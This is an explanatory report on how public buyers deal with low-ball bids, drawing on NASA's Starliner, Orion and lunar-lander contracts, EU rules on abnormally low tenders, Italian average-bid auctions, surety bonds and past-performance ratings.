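In September NASA changed its plan and now intends to order all six flights, as Mynavi News reported in *ボーイングの宇宙船「スターライナー」、2028年の有人飛行再開をめざす NASAが示した改修計画とは* (2026). Improvements to Starliner and the certification of a new rocket will cost NASA about $359 million more, according to Vesti.bg's *„Боинг“ връща капсулата „Старлайнър“ в Космоса през декември, но без астронавти*, which relayed an Associated Press report. Some of this is new work, because Starliner's current rocket is about to retire. The uncrewed flight is due in January 2027 and astronauts won't fly before 2028, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026).

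NASA's bargaining position has worsened because SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon and Falcon 9 in favour of its much larger Starship, although it hasn't set a date. If NASA gave up on Boeing, it could eventually have no American capsule that can reach the station. Boeing has leverage without making threats because both sides know that NASA couldn't replace it quickly.

So far SpaceX has charged NASA only $17 million extra to bring forward flights that Starliner was supposed to make, but a sole supplier could ask for much more.

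### Orion and the Space Launch System

NASA bought its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, and the rocket's crew capsule, Orion, mainly through cost-plus contracts. Orion cost about $3.5 billion more to develop than its $6.8 billion baseline and finished three years late, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). Orion accounts for almost three quarters of the overruns on all the major projects NASA had in development.

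A launch tower for a larger version of the rocket did worse. NASA signed a $383 million contract with the engineering firm Bechtel in 2019 to build it, and its value had grown to almost $1.6 billion when NASA stopped the work in February 2026, according to Keith's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*.

NASA's fixed-price contracts for lunar landers, by contrast, have so far grown by only 6 percent for SpaceX and less than 1 percent for Blue Origin (The Journal of Space Commerce, *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*).

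| Project | Payment | Growth | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Cost-plus | 51% | NASA's development baseline |
| Space Launch System, first version | Cost-plus | 30% by 2020 | NASA's development baseline |
| Second launch tower | Cost-plus | 314% | Contract at award |
| SpaceX lunar lander | Fixed-price | 6% so far | Contract at award |
| Blue Origin lunar lander | Fixed-price | Under 1% so far | Contract at award |

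These figures exaggerate the advantage of fixed prices. Growth in a cost-plus contract shows roughly how much more the work cost, but growth in a fixed-price contract shows only how much more NASA agreed to pay. If SpaceX spends twice what it expected on its lander, the extra spending won't appear in the table. Measured in the same way, Starliner would look much better than it deserves to. (GAO can't include Commercial Crew in its overrun figures at all, because NASA never set a cost baseline for it.)

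The baselines are also unequal. NASA set Orion's baseline in 2015, nine years after choosing Lockheed Martin to build the capsule, so overruns measured against it exclude any earlier cost growth.

Orion's mission is also harder than Crew Dragon's. Orion has to keep its crew alive around the Moon, days from home, and survive a much faster return to Earth. It carried astronauts around the Moon and back in April 2026, when Starliner, which had a fixed-price contract and an easier destination, had still not been certified. So a cost-plus contract can produce a working spacecraft if the buyer is willing to keep paying.

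Boeing also had a cost-plus contract to build a new upper stage for the Space Launch System. NASA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Reports* describes ineffective quality management, an inexperienced workforce and rising costs on the upgraded rocket. NASA abandoned the upgrade in 2026. Boeing was late under both fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, which suggests that the type of contract had less effect on its engineering than on who paid.

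SpaceX's success also makes it hard to tell how much the type of contract contributed to the results. Without SpaceX, the record of NASA's milestone programmes would consist of Orbital's cargo ship, a partner that ran out of money, a capsule that is about ten years late and some unfinished landers. Orbital's success is evidence that milestone contracts can work for other firms, though carrying cargo is easier than carrying people.

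A company's willingness to invest its own money also depends on whether it has other customers. SpaceX could spread the cost of Falcon 9 over satellite launches, so it had good reason to invest. Boeing has no similar market for Starliner. NASA hopes that private space stations will need crew capsules after the International Space Station retires around 2030, but nobody has built such a station yet.

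### Spacesuits and lunar landers

A supplier may also decide to stop work. In 2022 NASA chose Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace to compete to supply new spacesuits for the Moon and the space station. Two years later NASA and Collins agreed to remove Collins's orders from the contract. According to The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG*, a 2026 audit found that the original schedules had been unrealistic and the type of contract poorly suited to development work.

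NASA didn't have to pay Collins for suits it never received, but it now depends on Axiom for a Moon landing planned for 2028. If Axiom asks for more money or time, NASA can't threaten to switch to Collins. It also can't easily wait, because some of the equipment in the station's current suits is more than 40 years old.

NASA still has two suppliers for its lunar landers. SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, which must refuel in orbit before it can reach the Moon, so transferring fuel between two ships is the obvious test of whether SpaceX can keep its promise. SpaceX had planned to demonstrate the transfer in March 2026, already a year late, according to The Journal of Space Commerce, but hadn't done so by May. Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Starship Moon Lander Likely to Face More Delays* (2026) reported that the lander would have missed a landing in June 2027 and may not be ready for one in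 2028 either.

NASA could react because it learned of the delay before committing astronauts to a landing. It turned the next mission, Artemis III, into a practice docking near Earth with one or both landers, and will use whichever lander is ready first for the landing. It has also asked both companies for ways to speed up.

The original fixed-price contracts don't cover the practice docking or the faster schedule, and GAO warns that changes NASA asks for could increase the cost. NASA will have to negotiate those changes with firms that know it wants to land in 2028.

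## Rules for rejecting abnormally low tenders

Fixed prices and milestone payments let the low bidder win the contract but try to make it pay for the costs it underestimated. A buyer can also reject a suspiciously low bid before signing a contract. European law calls such a bid an abnormally low tender, meaning one so low that the buyer doubts the firm can do the work at that price.

### Asking the bidder to explain

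Public buyers in the EU follow Article 69 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). When a bid looks abnormally low, the buyer must ask the firm to explain its price. The firm might describe a cheaper construction method, an original design or unusually good terms from a supplier. The buyer then assesses the evidence in consultation with the firm, and may reject the bid only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for the low price. It must reject the bid if the price is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law, for example by paying less than a binding minimum wage. If state aid made the price low, the buyer can reject the bid for that reason alone only if the firm can't show in time that the aid was legal.

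Suppose three firms bid between 100 and 105 to build a road, and a fourth bids 72. The fourth firm explains that it owns a quarry next to the site, which saves it 18 on stone. The buyer's engineers can check that. When they ask about the remaining 10 of the gap between 72 and 100, the firm says its crews are unusually fast but offers no records from earlier jobs. The buyer may then reject the bid, but it can't adjust the price to 82 and compare the bids again. The same limit applies to American price realism checks.

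Article 69 sets no threshold for an abnormally low price. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2018) reports that Germany's federal procurement agency asks for an explanation whenever the lowest price is more than 20 percent below the next one. In Principle's *No fixed threshold for abnormally low prices in tenders* explains that in Poland no price automatically counts as dumping, even if it is more than 30 percent below both the other tenders and the buyer's budget. Buyers often find the rules hard to interpret, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025). The European Parliament has asked for a common method of assessing low prices, mainly because it worries about subsidised foreign firms.

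In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against automatically excluding every bid below some line, a practice that could save buyers time. Milan had used a formula to exclude the builder Fratelli Costanzo from a stadium contract. The court reasoned that a formula gives a firm with a genuinely low price no chance to prove it. The procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez Graells cites a later ruling that buyers also can't decide for themselves which factors count in rejecting a bid, although the law's list of relevant factors is not exhaustive.

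These restrictions apply fully only to large contracts. Italy was able to make automatic exclusion the normal way to award public works contracts worth less than about €5 million.

### The bid nearest the average

In an average-bid auction, the contract goes to the bid closest to an average of the bids, usually after the buyer discards the extremes. Governments adopted the method to avoid very low bids and the overruns that follow them. Decarolis found versions of it in Chile, China, Japan, Switzerland and several other countries.

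Florida's transport department has used a simple rule. If at least five firms bid, it drops the highest and lowest bids and picks the bid closest to the average of the rest. Suppose firms A to E could do a job for 75, 85, 95, 100 and 110, and the buyer will pay at most 130.

| What the firms do | Bids from A to E | Average without the extremes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bids its cost plus 5 | 80, 90, 100, 105, 115 | 98.3 | C, at 100 |
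| A aims at the average | 102, 90, 100, 105, 115 | 102.3 | A, at 102 |
| All expect an average of 120 | 120, 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120 | Drawn by lot, at 120 |
| C, D and E bid as a group | 120, 120, 128, 128, 128 | 125.3 | The group, at 128 |

In the first row, firm A loses because it is the cheapest. It and its rivals do better by ignoring their costs and guessing where the average will fall. Once they all expect 120, a firm that bids anything else will have the highest or lowest bid and be excluded. The buyer then pays 120 to a firm chosen at random, although A could have done the work for 75.

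The last row shows why firms form groups. With three of the five bids, C, D and E can pull the average towards their own price. The winner can then pass the work to C, the cheapest of the three. A firm can also do this without partners. *Bid Average Methods in Procurement* (Albano, Bianchi and Spagnolo, 2006) describes earlier research on contractors setting up dummy companies to submit matching bids.

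In Italy, the buyer set aside the top and bottom tenth of the bids and averaged the rest, then averaged the remaining bids below that figure. The lowest price above this second average won. Decarolis proves that if firms don't collude, they should all bid the highest price the buyer will accept, but firms actually offered discounts close to those that had won that buyer's earlier auctions, about 18 percent in Turin. Since guessing a discount takes much less work than estimating a cost, average-bid auctions attracted about 56 bids each, compared with 9 in auctions won by the lowest price.

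Timothy Conley and Francesco Decarolis studied the groups in *Detecting Bidders' Groups in Collusive Auctions* (2016), using a court case in Turin that involved 95 firms. The 276 auctions in the case attracted an average of 73 bidders, 30 of them in six groups. The largest group had 11 firms, or 15 percent of the bidders, but won 36 percent of the auctions. Groups also worked against each other, one trying to raise the average while another tried to lower it.

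### Turin switches to the lowest price

After the cartel case became public, the city of Turin replaced average-bid auctions with awards to the lowest acceptable bid in January 2003. The surrounding county did the same two months later. The national government challenged both reforms in court, and almost no other Italian authority could follow until 2006. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) could therefore compare changes in Turin with changes at similar authorities that had kept the average-bid rule. The study covers simple public works, mostly roads.

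Italian buyers had to check whether the lowest bid was reliable, and they rejected it in about 10 percent of lowest-price auctions. The switch is estimated to have added more days between opening the bids and naming a winner in the county than in the city, which suggests that the county stepped up its checks more. In the table, the reserve price is the most the buyer will pay.

| Estimated effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
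|---|---|---|
| Fall in the winning price | 13% of the reserve price | 8% of the reserve price |
| Rise in cost overruns on the winning bid | 6% of the reserve price | About 2%, not statistically significant |
| Rise in delays | 28% of the agreed time | About 9%, not statistically significant |
| Extra days to name a winner | 24–34 | 35–59 |

According to the abstract, renegotiation wiped out at least half of the saving. In the detailed results for the city, the loss is slightly smaller, between one third and one half. In the county, screening appears to have prevented most of the extra overruns and delays, but the initial saving was also about a third smaller. Even efficient firms have a reason to raise their prices if they expect a buyer to reject very low bids.

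After overruns, the city saved about 7 percent of the reserve price and the county about 6 percent, so screening doesn't seem to have made the roads cheaper. Its main benefit was that the county finished them closer to schedule. Screening also takes staff time, which Decarolis estimates at up to €19,000 per contract, assuming that two engineers work on the bids throughout the longest estimated delay. That would be about 2 percent of an average county contract.

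The evidence on screening is much weaker than the evidence on prices, because it comes from comparing two authorities that differed in other ways. The county depended more on money from the state, so it was less able to pay for overruns, and roads were one of its few main responsibilities. The estimated effects on overruns and delays also lost statistical significance when Decarolis allowed for separate trends at each authority, but the fall in winning prices remained significant.

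Albano and colleagues doubted that average-bid auctions would reduce opportunistic claims. A contractor that won at 120 can demand just as much for a change order as one that won at 80, because the winning price is already settled. The rise in overruns in the city suggests that the award rule does matter. One possible reason is that lowest-price auctions favour firms that plan to renegotiate, while average-bid auctions pick winners almost at random. Florida also reported overruns of only 4 percent under its average-bid rule, but by 2001 it had used the rule on just four projects, mostly mowing contracts.

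Italy later repeated the experiment nationally, with less success. From November 2008 it banned average-bid auctions for contracts above €1 million. Winning discounts rose from about 16 to 36 percent at the authorities that had to switch, but small authorities complained that they lacked the engineers and lawyers to screen bids properly. Milan feared that slow awards would delay construction for its 2015 World Expo. The government lifted the ban in May 2011, and even the county of Turin later went back to average-bid auctions to save time. Decarolis recommends a shared screening office at county or regional level, which could spread the cost of screening over many more contracts.

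### The cost of choosing almost at random

Which firm builds the road matters mainly because firms' costs differ. To find out how much it matters, Decarolis estimated firms' costs from 1,013 lowest-price auctions. He couldn't use bids from average-bid auctions because they reveal too little about costs. He then simulated which firms would have won under each rule.

In the simulations, the average-bid winner had higher costs than the lowest-price winner in 66 percent of auctions, and its costs were 16 percent higher on average. The extra cost is wasted labour and materials, separate from any extra profit the buyer pays.

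Collusion reduces the waste because a winning group can give the work to its cheapest member, as the simulation assumes it always does. Without groups, the average-bid winner's costs would have been 45 percent higher. The true loss is probably larger than 16 percent, since the model also assumes that firms in average-bid auctions are as efficient as those willing to compete on price.

### When the low bidder is simply efficient

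A very low bid may come from a firm that has found a better way to do the work, and a buyer that rejects it pays more for no benefit. Buyers that use an average-bid rule make this mistake systematically. Article 69 gives the firm a chance to defend its price, but the buyer must be good at judging the defence.

Suppose ten tenders each attract a low bid of 80 and a reliable second bid of 100. Four of the low bidders are efficient and will finish for 80. The other six will renegotiate until the buyer has paid 110.

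| Buyer's policy | Average final cost |
|---|---|
| Accept every low bid | 98 |
| Reject every low bid | 100 |
| Question the bidder and judge correctly three times in four | 95.5 |
| Question the bidder and judge correctly half the time | 99 |

Questioning the bidders saves this buyer 2.5 per tender, before staff costs, if its staff are right three times in four. If they do no better than guessing, the buyer would be better off accepting every low bid. This is a serious problem for a small town that builds one bridge in ten years.

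An efficient firm can usually point to something the buyer can check, such as a nearby quarry or machinery it has already paid for. A firm that plans to profit from change orders can't admit it and has to find another explanation, which some firms will manage, especially if real savings account for most of the gap. Questioning can also help an honest firm that has underestimated its costs (the winner's curse), because it may discover that it left out an item such as drainage. But engineers checking material prices are unlikely to notice that a firm is bidding low because it is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose.

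Rejecting a bid also leaves the buyer with fewer to choose from. EU tenders attracted an average of 3.4 bids in 2017–2024, down from 5.4 in 2006–2010, and the European Commission estimates that each additional bid lowers the price by 2.5 percent. With so few bids, their average is a poor guide to what the work should cost.

### The proposed Public Procurement Act

The EU may soon replace the directive. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state. It would address low bids mainly by giving price less weight. Buyers would normally award contracts on the best price-quality ratio, with quality worth at least 30 percent of the score, or 50 percent for labour-intensive contracts, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026).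 Under a "comply or explain" rule, a buyer could give quality less weight only if it secured quality through the specifications or the contract conditions and stated that it had done so, according to Mondaq's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Act*.

Giving technical merit a 30 percent weight is not much protection against a low bid. California used that weight in its high-speed rail tender, and the team with the lowest technical score still won on price.

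The proposal might also make it easier to recover a loss after award. Under the current directive, a buyer generally needs a new tender for a contract change worth more than 50 percent of the original price. An earlier, leaked draft dropped this ceiling and required only that buyers publish such changes in advance, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026). The adopted proposal also requires publication above 50 percent, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. It would let buyers make changes worth up to 15 percent of the initial contract value without a new tender, restoring a rule that the leaked draft had left out. The 15 percent limit already applies to construction.

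There is no sign yet of the common method for judging low prices that Parliament wanted. Neither the Commission's press release nor Loyens & Loeff's summary of the adopted proposal mentions abnormally low tenders. In July, Clifford Chance listed the rules on such tenders among those that might change, but didn't describe any change. Article 69 remains in force for now.

As of mid-November 2026, the proposal was still going through the legislative process. The Commission, Parliament and Council aim to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Public Procurement Act* (2026). The new rules would apply two years after entering into force, so buyers probably won't have to follow them before 2030. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised the minimum quality weights in April, and Clifford Chance considers them one of the parts of the proposal most likely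 to change.

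## Bonds, bankruptcy and past-performance records

A firm close to bankruptcy may bid below its expected cost without planning to recover the difference. Its owners gain if the job goes well, and limited liability caps their losses at what the company owns or has pledged if it goes badly.

### Why the weakest firm wins

Suppose a job will cost any firm either 80 or 120, with equal chance, and nobody finds out which until work has begun. A solvent firm breaks even on average by bidding 100, because it gains 20 half the time and loses 20 half the time. A firm that owns only 10 can't lose more than 10, so it breaks even at 90. A firm that owns nothing breaks even at 80, because it makes no profit if the job costs 80, and it closes down and loses nothing if the job costs 120.

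The lowest bid therefore comes from the firm most likely to fail. If that firm fails, the buyer has to pay another firm the full 120 and also bear the cost of delays, lawyers and a new tender. If these extra costs come to 30, the buyer pays 80 half the time and 150 half the time, an average of 115, compared with the 100 the solvent firm would have charged.

This example follows the model in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003), which also shows that inviting more bidders can make the problem worse. If one firm in five is weak, the chance that at least one weak firm bids is 49 percent with three bidders and 89 percent with ten. When all firms have the same costs, a weak firm wins whenever one bids. The model ignores the possibility that extra bidders include a more efficient firm, but that firm might not win either. A solvent firm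 whose costs were 10 lower would bid 90 and still lose to the firm that owns nothing.

More than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects with liabilities above $21 billion, according to *Managing risky bids* (Engel, Ganuza and colleagues, 2006). The paper names low bids by struggling firms as one cause, alongside the winner's curse and plans to renegotiate, but the bankruptcy total doesn't show how many of these contractors were already in trouble when they bid. For the late 19th century, Calveras and colleagues report that most firms that went bankrupt while building American public works had been close to bankruptcy before they won the contract.

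The same thing can happen when a government sells something. In 1996 the United States auctioned licences for a block of radio frequencies for around $10 billion and let the winners pay later, at low interest and without proper credit checks. Many bid too much, counting on renegotiation or bankruptcy if the licences turned out to be worth less than their bids. Several went bankrupt, and years later most of their licences were still tied up in court.

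### Making the bidder risk something

A buyer can ask for a deposit that it keeps if the contractor fails. Suppose the firm that owns nothing belongs to a wealthy businessman who keeps his money outside the company. If he has to pledge a deposit of 20, he loses it when the job costs 120, so the firm needs a bid of 100 to break even, like its solvent rival.

However, deposits can leave a contractor short of cash, as Calveras and colleagues explain in discussing letters of credit. A bank that issues a letter of credit promises to pay the buyer if the contractor fails, and it freezes some of the contractor's assets to cover the promise. A firm with 30 in the bank can normally survive losing 20 on a bad job. If the bank freezes 20, the firm has only 10 to keep the work going and may run out of money. The deposit requirement also prevents firms that can't raise 20 from bidding.

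A surety bond does not tie up the contractor's money. It is a guarantee from a specialised company, the surety. If the contractor defaults, the surety can finish the job itself, find another contractor, or pay the buyer up to the amount of the bond. The surety charges each firm a fee based on the risk, and the firm has to recover that fee through its bid. The table applies the model to the same job, ignoring interest.

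| What the firm owns | Bid without a bond | Bid with a bond of 20 | Bid with a bond of 40 | Fee for the bond of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A bond of 20 raises the weakest firm's bid to only 90, whereas a deposit of 20 would raise it to 100. The surety expects to pay out 20 half the time, so it charges 10, and the firm adds that 10 to its bid. With a bond of 40, the fee is 20, and the firm has to bid 100 to cover it. If the job then costs 120, the firm has 80 left after paying the fee, and the surety pays the other 40 needed to finish the work. The buyer pays 100 whichever firm wins, and the job always gets done.

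### How large a bond should be

The United States has required bonds on federal construction since 1894. Under the current law, the Miller Act of 1935, a performance bond normally covers 100 percent of the contract price. A separate payment bond protects subcontractors and suppliers and brings the total cover above 100 percent.

Calveras and colleagues argue that a bond for the full price can be excessive. The bond needed to remove the risk depends on how far costs might rise, not on the price of the job. In the example it is 40, although the price is 100. They assume that the surety must set aside the full amount of the bond and forgo the interest on it. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a bond of 40 would raise the price to 102, while a bond for the full price would raise it to about 105 without making the buyer any safer. If the same job could cost anything from 40 to 160, the buyer would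 need a bond of 120 to remove the risk, and a bond for the full price would be too small. They suggest smaller bonds for familiar work such as local roads than for projects like the Channel Tunnel.

Wambach and Engel (2010), in *Surety Bonds with Fair and Unfair Pricing*, dispute the assumption about interest. They argue that a surety should charge for the money it might actually lose, because it can invest its reserves while the bond is in force. An oversized bond then costs the buyer nothing extra, and cover for the full contract price can be the best choice. If sureties also add a margin in proportion to the risk, weak firms may have to bid more than solvent ones.

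The disagreement is about what sureties charge for. Wambach and Engel put American premiums at 0.5 to 3 percent of the project's value, adjusted for the individual contractor, so premiums depend on both the size of the job and the risk. Mark McCallum, the head of a trade association for bond agents, has said that a surety sees the same risk in a job even when the bond covers only part of it, because a default can cost the surety more than the bond's face value. If he is right, buyers who ask for smaller bonds won't save much.

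### Whom sureties turn away

A surety has its own money at stake, so it has good reason to investigate. It asks for audited accounts, cash-flow statements, a business plan, a list of completed jobs and letters of recommendation, and it examines the people who will run the work. A public buyer usually has to rely on cruder checks, such as whether a firm is up to date with its taxes and loans.

In the model, even a firm that owns nothing can get a bond for a fee equal to a fifth of the contract price. Real premiums are far lower, which suggests that sureties refuse the weakest firms instead of charging them more. Refusing them protects the buyer, but sureties may also refuse a competent new firm that has few assets and no record of completed jobs.

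Bond requirements can exclude even established firms from very large projects. As projects have grown, bonds for the full contract price have become too expensive for some bidders, and some American states have accepted bonds for only a quarter or a third of the cost, according to ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*. Many of these projects have gone well. In 2014, Indiana chose the Spanish company Isolux Corsán for a $325 million highway extension, at a price 30 percent below the next bid. The state required a performance bond of only 25 percent and a payment bond of 5 percent.

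Indiana ended the contract in 2017 after four delays. It recovered $50 million from the developer but had to spend $115 million more on construction and pay $12 million to bondholders. The low bid should have been a warning, and the legislature later told the state's finance agency to examine bidders' experience and accounts more closely. A full bond would have covered more of the loss. Requiring one might also have led a surety to refuse the company, although McCallum says sureties investigate just as carefully for a partial bond.

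### When tougher penalties attract weaker firms

Buyers often use penalties to discourage late or careless work. A firm that can't pay a penalty has little reason to fear it, which affects both who wins the contract and how they carry out the work.

*Pay for Performance in Procurement* (Ganuza, Gómez and Hanazono, 2023) illustrates this with two bidders. In a rescaled version of its example, a solvent firm can build a project for 100 and a firm with no assets can build it for 164. Extra effort adds to the contractor's costs but reduces the chance of poor work. The solvent firm raises its bid to cover that effort and any penalties it expects to pay, while the firm with no assets always bids 164. As in the model, the winner is paid the second-lowest bid.

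| Penalty for poor work | Solvent firm's bid | Winner | Price paid | Chance of poor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 136 | Solvent firm | 164 | 80% |
| 70 | 158 | Solvent firm | 164 | 65% |
| 90 | 170 | Firm that owns nothing | 170 | 97% |

Raising the penalty from 40 to 70 improves the work, but at 90 the contract goes to a firm that has far higher building costs and makes almost no effort, because it can lose only the 6 it has made on the contract. Ganuza and colleagues prove that in their model a higher penalty never leads to a richer or more efficient winner, and may lead to a poorer and less efficient one. Bonuses have the same effect, as long as firms can finance the work, because only the difference in pay between good and bad work matters.

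This might help explain why penalties in real contracts are so low. Ganuza and colleagues cite an estimate that delays to highway work in California cost the public $1.75 million a day, while the contractor paid a penalty of $40,000. But they also cite a study of Minnesota highways which found that stronger penalties would do more good than harm, so California's may be too low. The danger depends on how many weak firms bid, and it should be smaller for a buyer that requires a bond large enough to cover the penalty as well as the building costs.

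### The value of the next contract

A contractor with plenty of money may still bid honestly because it wants to be hired again. This works only if the future contracts it would lose are worth more than the gain from one low-ball. If d is the chance, after each contract, that an honest firm gets another, it can expect d/(1 − d) more contracts on average. It will bid honestly if

**profit per contract × d/(1 − d) > gain from one low-ball**

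Suppose low-balling once earns a firm an extra 20, and each honest contract earns it 5. If each honest contract has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, the firm can expect nine more, worth 45, so it does better by bidding honestly. If the chance is 70 percent, its future contracts are worth only about 12, and it does better by low-balling.

Deterrence also depends on the buyer recognising low-ball bids. If it recognises only 40 percent of them, the firm's expected loss of future profit falls from 45 to 18, which isn't enough to deter it. Strong price competition also weakens deterrence. If rivals push the profit on an honest contract down from 5 to 2, nine more contracts are worth only 18. A buyer that squeezes its suppliers' profits therefore gives them less reason to protect their reputations.

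Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, presents a similar condition from a 1996 model by Jean Tirole. In one version, new suppliers must take an initial loss to prove themselves, and later earn it back through higher prices. So an unusually low bid from a new firm may be an honest attempt to build a record.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, examined 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. Nobody knows how hard such software will be to write until work begins, and each side can blame the other for delays. Under a fixed price, the firm pays for any overrun, but the buyer is tempted to demand more than it ordered. Firms therefore prefer to charge for time and materials, and Olken explains that buyers should accept this only from firms they trust.

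Both the contracts and the way the two sides settled the final bill varied with signs of a good reputation. This supports the theory, but the pattern may also arise because older firms and repeat suppliers are better at writing software or have clients who know more clearly what they want.

A study of Californian highway subcontractors by Ricard Gil and Justin Marion comes closer to testing the condition. They found that firms which had worked together before bid lower, but only if they could expect more business, according to the review in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2013).

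### Rating suppliers in Rome

Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome, tried to create this incentive. After several fatal accidents, it began in October 2007 to inspect its electrical contractors against 136 safety and quality requirements. It chose the sites and inspectors at random. For two months the contractors thought Acea was just modernising its paperwork. In December Acea announced that their ratings would eventually count for 25 percent of the score in its auctions, with price making up the rest.

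Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, found that contractors met about 25 percent of the inspected requirements before Acea announced the ratings. Compliance rose to more than 80 percent before the first auction that used the ratings, in May 2010, and later to about 90 percent. Nearly all contractors improved, and the gains were largest on the requirements that carried the most weight. Blackouts also became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, while Acea's water service, which the ratings didn't cover, changed little. Acea was already inspecting sites before the announcement, so inspections alone can't easily explain the change.

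The cost is harder to judge. Before the announcement, winning bidders offered Acea an average discount of 21.7 percent on its reserve price. Afterwards, while Acea still awarded contracts on price alone, the average fell to 19.0 percent, while the average at the comparison utilities rose from 21.3 to 23.0 percent. Based on these averages, Acea seems to have paid more. But its discounts first rose and then fell, and prices dropped again once the ratings counted. Andreyanov and colleagues, some of whom helped design the system, conclude from a fuller analysis that the improvement cost Acea virtually nothing. They value the safer work at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year and the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million.

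Acea used the ratings in only 36 auctions before new managers dropped them in 2011. Contractors disliked the system, which is estimated to have cut the winner's profit by about 12 percent. It was also legally doubtful, because EU law restricts buyers to scoring the bid rather than the bidder. Compliance stayed at around 90 percent after that, but Acea had kept the inspections and given its inspectors the power to stop work after a serious violation.

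The inspectors checked machinery, safety and workmanship, but did not check whether the contractor had bid below its costs or demanded extra money later. Acea's experience shows that contractors respond strongly to a record they expect to matter, but not that a record would make their bids more honest. To discourage low-balling, a buyer would have to record how the final price of the original work compared with the bid.

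### Letting officials use what they remember

A buyer can also take past performance into account informally, by choosing which firms to invite. Coviello and colleagues studied Italian public works at a time when officials could easily choose the firms for contracts below €300,000 but usually had to hold an open auction above that value. In their preliminary draft, firms that had worked for a buyer before were less likely to win again just above the threshold than just below it. The number of bidders and the winning discounts did not change noticeably.

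Officials who can choose firms may be rewarding good work or helping their friends. Large firms that had worked for the buyer before had shorter delays, especially on contracts below the €300,000 threshold, which is consistent with officials rewarding good work. But the overall evidence on delays was inconclusive. A suspicious number of road contracts were also just below the threshold, possibly because officials had split larger jobs to avoid open auctions. Coviello and colleagues therefore concentrated on buildings, which are harder to split.

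### The American performance database

A 1994 US law made past performance an important factor in awarding federal contracts. Officials now record their evaluations in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS), grading each contractor from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory" on matters such as quality, schedule and management. Buyers in other agencies can consult the grades before they choose a contractor.

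Past-performance grades have traditionally included cost control, but not for ordinary fixed-price contracts, because the contractor is supposed to bear any overrun. A builder that bids low and recovers its loss through change orders can therefore finish on time with a good record.

The database also depends on busy officials. Federal auditors have found late or missing evaluations, and grades with too little explanation to support them. An official who gives a low grade has to justify it, and the contractor can dispute it and ask for a more senior review. A satisfactory grade avoids the argument, and may also suit an official who chose the contractor and doesn't want to draw attention to a mistake. But if almost every firm gets a good grade, the next buyer can't use the record to choose between them, and a firm has little to lose by low-balling.

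### Escaping a bad record

The simplest way to escape a bad record is to start a new company. Calveras and colleagues note that this is easy in construction, because a firm can subcontract everything and needs few assets of its own. The buyer then has to decide how to treat a bidder with no history. Under American law, it may not rate such a firm favourably or unfavourably on past performance. The Italian utility Acea gave newcomers the average rating of the other bidders.

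Under Acea's scoring rule, if a firm met only half of the requirements and its rivals averaged 90 percent, it could have started a new company that would also have received 90 percent. The gain would have been worth as much as cutting its price by 13 percent of the reserve price. Starting again is more tempting under harsher systems. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, for example, can exclude a contractor for up to five years after three violations in twelve months.

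Giving newcomers a poor rating would remove the temptation to escape a bad record by opening a new company, but it would also keep out honest new firms. Acea's rule was meant to avoid this problem, which Butler, Carbone, Conzo and Spagnolo studied in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Some of the rating systems they tested discouraged new firms from entering, but well-designed ones encouraged entry and improved quality without raising the buyer's costs. However, participants in such an experiment can't close one company and open another in a relative's name. A real buyer would also need to find out who owns and manages each new bidder and count their previous companies' records against the new one.

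A contractor with a poor record can buy one with a good record, then bid through its new subsidiary while its own managers run the work. A client that looks only at the subsidiary's record will miss the change in management.

A builder that has low-balled one town doesn't need to hide its record from the next if the towns don't share information. Acea could rate its contractors reliably because it ran many auctions for similar work, but a small town rarely awards enough contracts to build a useful record. Large buyers have better records but sometimes have too few suppliers to act on them. The Air Force, for example, plans to buy 75 more tankers from Boeing without a competition, even though it knows how late and defective the first ones were.

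## Scoring price against quality, schedule and risk

Acea scored its contractors on how they had worked in the past. More often, buyers score what a firm promises for the job on offer, such as stronger materials or an earlier finish. Economists call a competition on price and other promises together a scoring auction. In the simplest kind, the buyer announces what each level of quality is worth to it in money, and the contract goes to the firm with the highest

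**V(q) − p**

Here p is the firm's price, q is the quality it promises, and V(q) is the buyer's value for that quality. In 2021, public buyers awarded 57 percent of contracts above €150,000 on both price and quality, according to Camboni (2023), who cites the EU's tender database.

A scoring auction gives firms credit for better work, but a low-balling bidder can then exaggerate its quality or speed as well as understate its costs.

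### Rewarding quality less than it is worth

Che (1993) showed in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* that a buyer does best with a scoring rule that rewards quality less than the buyer values it. A firm that is unusually good at producing quality has an advantage over its rivals, and a larger reward for quality lets it turn more of that advantage into profit.

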